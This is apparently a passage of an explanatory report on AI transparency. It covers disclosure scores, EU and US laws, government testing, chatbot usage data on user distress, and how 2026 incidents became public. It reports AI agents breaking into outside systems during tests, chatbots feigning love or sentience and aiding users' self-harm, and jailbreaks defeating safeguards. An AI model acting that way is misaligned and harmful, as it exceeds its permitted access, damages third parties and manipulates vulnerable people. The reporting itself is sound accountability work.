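The rule for this point doesn't require anyone outside IBM to confirm the measurement, so a company can score well with claims that outsiders cannot verify. A company can also earn points by having nothing to disclose. IBM got three points for questions about training data newly written by people because it said it had acquired none, and two more because it does not train on its customers' prompts. It got another for describing how it pays its data suppliers, even though its contract with one, Webhose, forbids it to reveal the terms.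 IBM's total of 95 does not mean the public can see 95% of what there is to know about its models.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The table shows the points each of the 13 companies in the latest edition earned for its disclosures about risks and about usage.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Risks (out of 5) | Usage data (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
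| IBM | 64 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 2 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Meta's transparency score fell by almost half and Mistral's by two thirds between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. The researchers scored an open-weight model from Mistral in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

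The fall in the average score, from 58 to 41, exaggerates how much companies changed. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points rather than 17. Most of the rest came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged a little over 60, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

Even the six-point fall is not a like-for-like comparison, because the researchers redesigned the questions. They kept nine of the 100 indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Some became harder to meet. A company could once get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

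The rise in scores between 2023 and 2024 is also hard to interpret because the method changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* reports that the eight companies scored in both years gained 19 points on average. In 2023 the researchers scored only what they could find in public. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in reports, and the companies used these to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The companies disclosed this information largely because the researchers asked for it.

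Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said that its team was too busy, and another that it did not consider itself an AI developer. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those that companies wrote, partly because less open companies are less likely to take part and partly because some of the answers exist only inside the company. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but only commented on the researchers' version in 2025, so its five-point drop in score may not mean that it became more secretive.

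Some companies clearly disclosed less over time. In 2024 OpenAI stated that it trained its model on Microsoft's cloud service, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. AI21 Labs reported training one model on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) but gave no figure for its next one. OpenAI described in some detail how it detected people who misused GPT-4 and when it would suspend them, but for its later model o3 it wrote little more than that the model could refuse to make certain images.

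The 2025 edition is still the latest. Its scores apply to models such as o3 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced several times. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026, a different publication with a similar name, repeated the fall from 58 to 40 without measuring it again. News reports such as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) then took the figures from the AI Index.

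### What companies leave out

Companies disclosed least about the contents of their training data (15% of the available points on average), how people use their models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effect on society (29%). They averaged 69% for their rules on acceptable use, which they have to tell customers about, whereas they can sell a model without disclosing its training data.

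A company's total score is a poor measure of how much it discloses about risks, because many of the points are for things like water consumption or the company's organisation chart. OpenAI's total was barely half that of AI21 Labs, but both earned the same number of points for risks.

Companies also publish less about risks than about abilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Of these four, only IBM published enough code and prompts for an outsider to repeat the tests. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but none gave enough detail for an outsider to reproduce it.

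No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. If a model has already seen a test's questions and answers, a good result may show only that it remembers them. This also applies to tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders who lack the training data cannot easily rule out memorization, even if they have the model and every test question.

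The scores are not evidence that size alone makes companies secretive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 38. The other eight averaged 42, but they included both the three most transparent companies and the three least transparent. Mistral and Midjourney, which are much smaller than Google, earned no points for disclosing what went into their models.

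Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company values it, because companies under similar pressure behave so differently. Their results also suggest that a company's customers influence how much it discloses, since three of the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the legal risk, so it has reason to ask what is in the model, while people who use a free chatbot rarely ask and could do little with the answer.

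However, IBM and Writer do not build frontier models. Among companies that do, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into a model. The developers whose models probably took the most computing power to train also disclosed the least about that computing power. Wan and colleagues doubt that commercial pressure will change this soon, and suggest that governments may need to intervene.

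The Index discloses its own links to the industry. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the Index, the scores were final by then and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in Europe must publish a summary of the model's training data and have a policy on copyright. It must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

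These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office spent that year helping companies comply, collecting information from them and holding technical discussions. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate and fine companies. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

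A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing a code of practice that independent experts drafted. Seven of the companies in the Index had signed in full by late 2025, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Midjourney, AI21 Labs and the two Chinese companies had not signed it, but the Act applies to them anyway. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documents they prepare for the AI Office. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, note that the Act itself requires little public disclosure.

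California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives the public more information. It took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 180 times as many as IBM reported for Granite. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

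Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish under SB 53. They must describe and justify the omissions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of the reports that does not identify the companies.

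New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York amended it to follow California's law closely, but the act gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

| Law | What companies must disclose | From | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | The public |
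| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including how the company tested the model | Same dates | The AI Office, on request |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Same dates | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | January 2026 | The public, with omissions |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 | The Office of Emergency Services |
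| California SB 53 | Full text of what the company left out of its public documents | January 2026 | Nobody outside, as a rule; the company must keep it |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | January 2027 | The public, with omissions |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | January 2027 | The Department of Financial Services |

None of these laws makes a company publish its usage records. The EU gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest social media platforms, but its AI Act gives no such right to researchers who study chatbots. California's law focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Harm from a chatbot that slowly worsens the delusions of many separate users does not obviously qualify, so the company could comply with the law without telling the public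 about it.

California's $500 million threshold also exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply from the law's strictest duties.

### Whether companies comply in Europe

The public can check whether a company has met one of the EU's requirements, which is to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for these summaries that applies to every developer. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time* (2025), companies must publish the summary on their own websites and wherever they distribute the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. They can say less about data they license from other companies than about other data.

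For several months, the largest companies did not publish the required summaries of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the requirement took effect, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, much as they had for earlier models. Mistral's technical documentation included a section on data, but that section was also far less detailed than the template requires.

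In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could still find no training data summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. They assessed the five summaries they had found, mostly from open-source developers, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The best came from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort. The researchers argued that if small teams could meet the requirement, well-funded companies could too, and suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

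The difference in grades may have more to do with what each developer risks by disclosing than with its resources. Small teams showed that the work is manageable, but an open-source developer that deliberately chose data it is allowed to share gives up much less by describing that data than a company defending itself against copyright claims.

The finding of March 2026 no longer holds. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland that hosts the assessments, counted the summaries again in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had now published some. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later grew to 80 summaries, including ones from Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It also lists 46 models that the group believes should have a summary but for which it could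 find none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and several versions of Google's Gemini. The number missing has risen partly because companies have released more models.

The timing suggests that companies published because of the threat of fines, since the duty itself had not changed. Some companies might have been preparing summaries anyway, and the template was only a few days old when the duty began. But OpenAI and Google had both released major models in the meantime without publishing a summary.

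Readers still learn rather little from the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab grades each one for transparency and usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. OpenAI's summaries get a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Most of Anthropic's get a C and a D+, and Google's two get a C+ and a C. These grades are the group's judgement, using a method it describes in a peer-reviewed paper. The AI Office, which is investigating whether companies have complied, may be more lenient.

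The group gives concrete reasons for its low marks. Companies are supposed to list in the template the websites they collected text from, but as of August 2026 none had. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Each version contains different pages, so readers can't work out what the model learned from. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a given date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, which leaves readers unable to tell whether it did.

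Some summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. Google used one document for a family of models, even where their training differed considerably, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones.

### Government testing institutes

Governments can also learn about models by testing them. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Neither began with legal power to demand a model from a company. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Private evaluators also test unreleased models under contracts with the companies.

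The two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They checked whether the models could help with biological research, hacking and software development. They also tried known tricks for getting past Claude's safeguards, and most of the tricks worked. Officials knew the results before each model's release, but the institutes didn't publish them until about four weeks after the release for Claude and two weeks after for o1.

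In 2024 the British institute said it would publish selected results but withhold details that were commercially sensitive or affected national security. It would also keep some of its methods confidential so that companies could not prepare their models for the tests. It said it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. These policies are sensible for an institute that depends on companies' goodwill, but they prevent the public from knowing whether it has published everything important it found.

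The institutes don't need permission to test open-weight models. In September 2025 the American institute published a highly critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, after downloading them and running them on its own computers. It reported, for example, that agents built on one DeepSeek model were much more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. The American government had a political interest in criticizing a Chinese rival, but other researchers could download the same models and check the claims. They could not do that with a closed model that a company had shown to the institute in confidence.

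An institute with early access to a company's models may leave the public little better informed, even if it helps the government a great deal. If it finds a serious fault and the company fixes it before release, people are safer but don't know why. If the company releases the model anyway, people depend on the institute to tell them about the fault. An institute that needs the company's consent to see its next model has some reason to be tactful, and the fewer frontier companies there are, the more it would lose if one withdrew its consent.

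### Reasons for withholding information

Anthropic gave the Index's researchers the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 33 indicators. Google acknowledged the same for 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them.

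Google's strongest argument is that rivals could copy its methods. It told the researchers that the amount of computing used to train a model might not reveal much by itself, but could help a competitor who also knew the model's size, design and training data. This is plausible, and the public would gain fairly little from the exact number. IBM and Writer disclosed their figures without obvious harm, but few rivals would want to copy a model as small as IBM's Granite 3.0 8B.

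Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding the results of safety tests. Knowing that Gemini sometimes gives dangerous advice would not help a competitor build a better chatbot, although the competitor could use the information in its advertising. Usage figures are commercially valuable, and raw conversations are private, but a company could publish rounded totals and broad categories. Anthropic has published analyses of how people use Claude that do not identify individual users.

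Google also argued that details about training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful text where the company is likely to collect it. A list of sites published after training cannot help anyone poison that model's data, but it could help them poison the next model's if the company collects text from the same sites again. Companies could reduce this risk by delaying publication. They also seem able to discuss security in general terms when they want to, since eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their models from theft.

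The danger of misuse justifies some secrecy about test results. If a company finds that a series of questions gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it should not publish the questions. California's law lets companies publish a summary and withhold the details, but outsiders then cannot check whether the summary is fair. A regulator with enough experts could read the full version on the public's behalf, but the law does not require companies to submit it routinely.

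The risk of being sued gives companies another reason to keep quiet, though they mention it less often. Authors, publishers and websites are suing several of them over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Wan and colleagues think these lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that publishing evidence of risks could also make a company easier to sue. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it had assessed by August 2026 mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. The companies may have had innocent reasons for leaving those sources out, but they are the ones a claimant would most want to know about.

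Competition makes some of these motives stronger. A company with many capable rivals has more to lose from revealing its methods than a monopolist does. Blankvoort and colleagues believe that developers became more secretive about training data because they were racing each other. Breaking up the largest companies could therefore make training methods more secret. It would be more likely to increase disclosure of test results and other information that business customers want, because customers who don't get it could buy from a competitor.

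## Records of how people use chatbots

A test can show that a chatbot sometimes gives a suicidal person a dangerous answer, but only the usage records can show how many suicidal people use the chatbot or how often they get such an answer. The EU, California and New York laws on frontier models leave those records with the companies, so the public depends on a company choosing to count these cases and publish the results. In October 2025 OpenAI did both for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT's users.

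### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) appeared about two months after a California family sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, who had died by suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI's post was mainly about improvements to its model, but it also included these estimates:

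| Sign of distress | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

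OpenAI's post gave no number of users. Earlier that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If so, 0.15% of users is 1.2 million people a week whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. It is fair to call these totals "disturbingly large", as the newsletter Platformer did when it published them, and also to call such conversations "extremely rare", as OpenAI did.

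The three totals add up to almost three million people, but OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of distress, so the combined number could be anywhere between 1.2 million and 2.96 million. It is also unclear how many people the estimates would cover over a year, though OpenAI could work this out from its records. The yearly total for suicidal planning would be close to 1.2 million if the same people return every week, but many times higher if most of them show signs of it in only one week.

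Only OpenAI could have produced these figures. If fifty companies had shared ChatGPT's users equally, each would have had about 24,000 users showing signs of suicidal planning each week, so any of them could have published a similar estimate.

### What the estimates leave unknown

OpenAI did not publish how often its detection system makes mistakes. In a footnote, it explains that a system sensitive enough to find most of the worrying conversations will also flag some harmless ones. It compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

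Depending on the size of these errors, the system could flag the same share of users even if the number planning suicide were very different. Suppose that 1,000 out of every million users are planning suicide, and that the system finds 800 of them but wrongly flags 700 other people. It flags 1,500 people per million, or 0.15%, and nearly half of them are false alarms. Now suppose that 2,500 out of every million are planning suicide, and that the system finds 1,500 of them and flags nobody by mistake. It again flags 0.15%. Among 800 million users, 800,000 people would be planning suicide in the first case and two million in the second. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI's post does not rule out either case, and OpenAI does not say there whether it corrected its estimate for such errors.

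Outsiders also cannot tell whether the rate is rising. OpenAI warned that its definitions and methods would change, so later figures might not be comparable with the first ones. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users that February. In August, NPR multiplied that number by the old rate of 0.15% to get more than 1.35 million people a week in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The extra 150,000 people come entirely from the growth in users, not from a new measurement of the rate. The actual rate may have changed, because OpenAI had changed its models and newer users may differ from earlier ones. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a study discussed below of chatbot users with serious mental health problems, also cites the old rate.

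California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The law was written with companionship apps in mind, so its coverage of general assistants such as ChatGPT may be disputed. The count would also rise if a company merely made its detection system more sensitive.

Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT had helped these people, harmed them or made no difference. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and someone who asks ChatGPT about everything else may well mention them. To find out, researchers would need to know how users fared afterwards and compare them with similar people who did not use ChatGPT. OpenAI's logs do not include this information because they record only what happens during chats.

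The logs record how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI said an update had reduced undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but it didn't give the rate before or after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but the first would leave ten times as many undesirable replies.

The absolute scores that OpenAI did publish come from tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it said the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News was therefore wrong to report the result as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. Such a test may also overstate a new model's improvement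 if the company picks cases that the old model got wrong.

OpenAI used language models to grade the replies. Clinicians separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies and also preferred the new model, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

OpenAI has continued to publish scores of this kind. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance and self-harm among users under 18. OpenAI warns that these results are not estimates of how often such problems occur in typical use.

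### The companies' own studies of use

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published broader studies based on their usage records. The largest from OpenAI is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues, including the Harvard economist David Deming. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. To protect privacy, software removed identifying details and a language model sorted the messages by topic, so that no researcher read them. To check the sorting, the researchers compared the model's labels with human judgement on a separate, public collection of chats.

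About 1.9% of the messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, deleted conversations and banned accounts. They had good reasons for most of these exclusions, but one might expect to find problems in the excluded conversations. For example, a teenager's deleted conversation about self-harm would be left out because of both the user's age and the deletion.

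Anthropic's method, Clio, dates from 2024, and the company first demonstrated it on a million conversations. Anthropic's model Claude summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group without personal details, and analysts see only groups that include enough different people. Clio works well for finding common uses, but it is less suited to finding a rare harm that affects each person differently, because those conversations may never form a group large enough to appear.

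Strauss and colleagues complained in 2025 that Clio covered only people who used Anthropic's own app, not businesses that used Claude through the API. In September 2025 Anthropic added API traffic to its Economic Index, a series of reports that matches conversations to the tasks people do in their jobs. The Index gives outsiders aggregated data to analyse, but the data cover work rather than distress. In a separate study in June 2025, Anthropic found that people wanted emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with Claude.

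Anthropic's 2.9% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 1.9%, because Anthropic counted conversations, OpenAI counted messages, and their categories differ. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users. Each company chose a reasonable measure for its own purpose, but because the measures differ, nobody can say whether users of Claude or ChatGPT are more likely to be in distress.

Companies can also choose figures that make their products look good. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) stated that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week, but did not explain how the company calculated this. "Information" is a broad category, and a teenager who asks one homework question and then spends the evening talking to the chatbot about self-harm would presumably count toward that figure.

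On October 7, 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenage use. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. Even a share that small could be many teenagers, since 2% of ten million is 200,000. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* reports that more than 80% of these long sessions included at least one prompt related to learning. A single such prompt is enough for a session to be counted, so the figure is weak evidence of how teenagers spent the rest of the session.

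The same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk". The institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, had tested more than 4,000 prompts. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents received no alerts. OpenAI replied that links and alerts can take hours to become active, and that much of the testing might have finished before then. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could largely settle the dispute by publishing how many alerts it sends to real parents and how long they take to arrive.

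### What outsiders use instead

Researchers without access to a company's records have built their own collections of chatbot conversations. The best known is WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They gave people free access to ChatGPT through a public website in exchange for consent to record and publish the conversations, and gathered about a million, which anyone can read. But people who seek out a free chatbot on a site for AI developers are not typical users, and someone in distress may avoid a service that publishes what they write. WildChat is also becoming outdated, because its early conversations were with models that OpenAI has since replaced.

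Some people donate their own chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Every participant's chatbot had claimed romantic feelings or a strong friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. The researchers found many cases in which chatbots responded to suicidal or violent thoughts by helping the user act on them.

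Conversations with such tactics were twice as long as those without. The researchers suspect that the tactics may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply attached might also have invited declarations of love and stayed longer regardless. Because everyone in the study reported harm, it can't show how often chatbots behave this way with people who aren't harmed. A company could run the same analysis on millions of ordinary conversations.

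Reports without full chat logs are easier to collect. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from other people. Delusions appeared in 102 of them (55%), but this figure can't be used to estimate the rate among chatbot users, since people came forward because something had gone wrong. Users had lost insight, meaning that they no longer recognised their beliefs as symptoms, in 22% of the first-hand reports and 60% of the second-hand ones. One would expect this gap if people who still believe their delusions rarely report them.

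Researchers can survey people who use any company's chatbot and ask them about the rest of their lives. Scientific American cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American teenagers said they used ChatGPT. NPR mentions a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten adults said they used digital tools for their mental health, a category that covers far more than chatbots. People surveyed also may not remember or admit what they typed.

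Surveys are better than logs for finding out why people confide in a chatbot, because users may never mention their reasons in the chat. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) used Reddit posts to design a survey of people who had serious mental health problems and had turned to AI for support. The researchers asked what these people wanted a chatbot to do and not do in a crisis. Earlier studies link the feeling of being a burden to suicidal thoughts, so people who talk to ChatGPT to spare their families may be the ones whose families should know they are struggling.

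Families have made some of the most detailed records public. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how ill she was. Months later, the friend asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop and found that she had been confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Rottenberg's mother shared the nearly 1,800-page record with NPR. If nobody had been able to open the laptop, OpenAI might have had the only copy.

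Lawsuits can reveal more than a family's copy of the chats, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If this is right, the company had automated warnings about him as well as a transcript, and no survey or donated chat could have shown that those warnings existed. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either side's account of the chats.

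Lawsuits also reveal only the worst cases in which somebody found the chats and either could afford to sue or found a lawyer willing to take the risk. A settlement can end the disclosures early. Even a hundred lawsuits would not show what share of its suicidal users ChatGPT harms, whether one in a thousand or one in ten.

### A proposal for tiered access

Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their records to different groups on different terms. They compare this with financial markets, where firms have to report their trades. A company whose product was used for high-risk purposes would provide three streams of data through a secure API. The first would record events in the service, using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's presence noticeably changes the results. The second would record the steps the system took to produce its answers. The third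 would give the model's version, training methods and known limitations, so that researchers could connect a change in behaviour to a change in the model.

University researchers with verified identities could see samples up to a fixed size. Accredited auditors would get deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel a company to produce what they needed. Safe harbours would protect the companies that shared data and the researchers who used it.

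Samples of a fixed size would not help academics much with rare harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It could easily include eight or 25 by chance, so the researchers could say only that the rate was between roughly 0.08% and 0.25%. A company could add more of the conversations it had flagged, but the researchers would be relying on the detection system they wanted to check.

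Privacy is the most serious objection. Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she had told nobody else, and removing her name from 1,800 pages would not have made them anonymous. Differential privacy, which adds noise to data, protects people well in counts and averages, but adding noise to a conversation makes it useless to someone who wants to read what the chatbot said. Users might also stop confiding in chatbots if they thought strangers would read their messages, which would be a loss for the people chatbots help.

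Users' conversations are already not completely private. OpenAI has said that human reviewers look at some flagged conversations and may refer imminent threats against other people to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A federal court has also ordered OpenAI, over its privacy objections, to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case. Given that order, it is hard to argue that no auditor could safely examine a few thousand conversations about suicide.

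A cheaper way to protect users is to keep the conversations inside the company. Academics could write the instructions for sorting them, and the company could run those instructions on its own machines and release only the totals. Chatterji and colleagues worked in roughly this way. An auditor would need to check that the company ran the instructions faithfully.

Strauss and colleagues expect the cost to be small, because companies already collect these records and widely used software can put them into a standard format. Beyond this technical work, someone would have to vet researchers, remove personal details, run secure facilities and pay clinicians to read conversations, and Strauss and colleagues give no estimate for any of it. OpenAI could afford this more easily than a small company could, so the expense might strengthen the largest firms unless the rules applied only to companies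 with more than a certain number of users. Limiting the rules to high-risk products would not solve this, because people use the same general chatbot for recipes and for suicidal crises.

Companies would also resist because anyone suing them could use the logs as evidence. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose something like the rules for American banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. The law protects banks from being sued over reports they make in good faith and punishes them for failing to report.

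However, a bank mostly reports on its customers, whereas an AI company would be reporting on its own product, so it would want protection from lawsuits over the harm as well as over the disclosure. A safe harbour that broad would let a company escape a lawsuit by handing over its logs, and families like the Raines would lose their claims so that the public could learn more. A narrower one would let families sue over the harm, but not over the data sharing itself if the company had done it properly. Companies would like this less, so access would probably have to be compulsory.

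Another drawback of the comparison with banks is that their reports are confidential, and a bank may not even reveal that it has filed one. A similar system for chatbots could inform regulators without informing the public. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to order OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measure and limit harm to children, but such orders don't require the agency to publish the answers.

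Of the three groups, auditors could do the most to check OpenAI's October 2025 estimates. They could have clinicians read a few thousand flagged conversations and a much larger number of unflagged ones, then calculate how often the system was wrong. They could repeat this every year with the same definitions to see whether the rate was rising. If their confidentiality agreement allowed them to publish the totals, the public would learn both results without seeing any conversations.

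## How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

AI companies keep records of what their models do in internal tests, as well as records of customers' chats. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched the test records and found break-ins that their staff had missed. The tests involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each step. Between April and July, agents at the two companies broke into other organisations' computer systems while trying to complete their assigned tasks.

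A company may be slow to report a break-in by its AI agents because it has neglected to find out what they did, or because it knows and is keeping it secret. The table distinguishes these two reasons in three cases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, and got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations that the company did not name.

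| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | July 11 | June 19 | April, for the earliest |
| Company knew | July 20 | August 12 at the latest | July 24 |
| Company told the victim | July 20 | September 10 | July 27, but could not reach one |
| Public learned of the break-in | July 16 | September 24 | July 30 |
| Who told the public first | The victim | The government | The company |
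| Days before the company knew | 9 | Up to 54 | 85 to 114, for the earliest |
| Days it knew before telling the victim | 0 | At least 29 | 3 |
| Days it knew before the public learned its role | 1 | At least 43 | 6 |

The dates for Hugging Face come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, and those for the three organisations from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Most of the Medicare dates, which are in Australian time, come from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts these messages in chronological order. The dates on which each company first knew about an incident are the hardest to check, because the evidence is inside the company.

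### Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself discovered the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described a break-in by AI agents over a weekend. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

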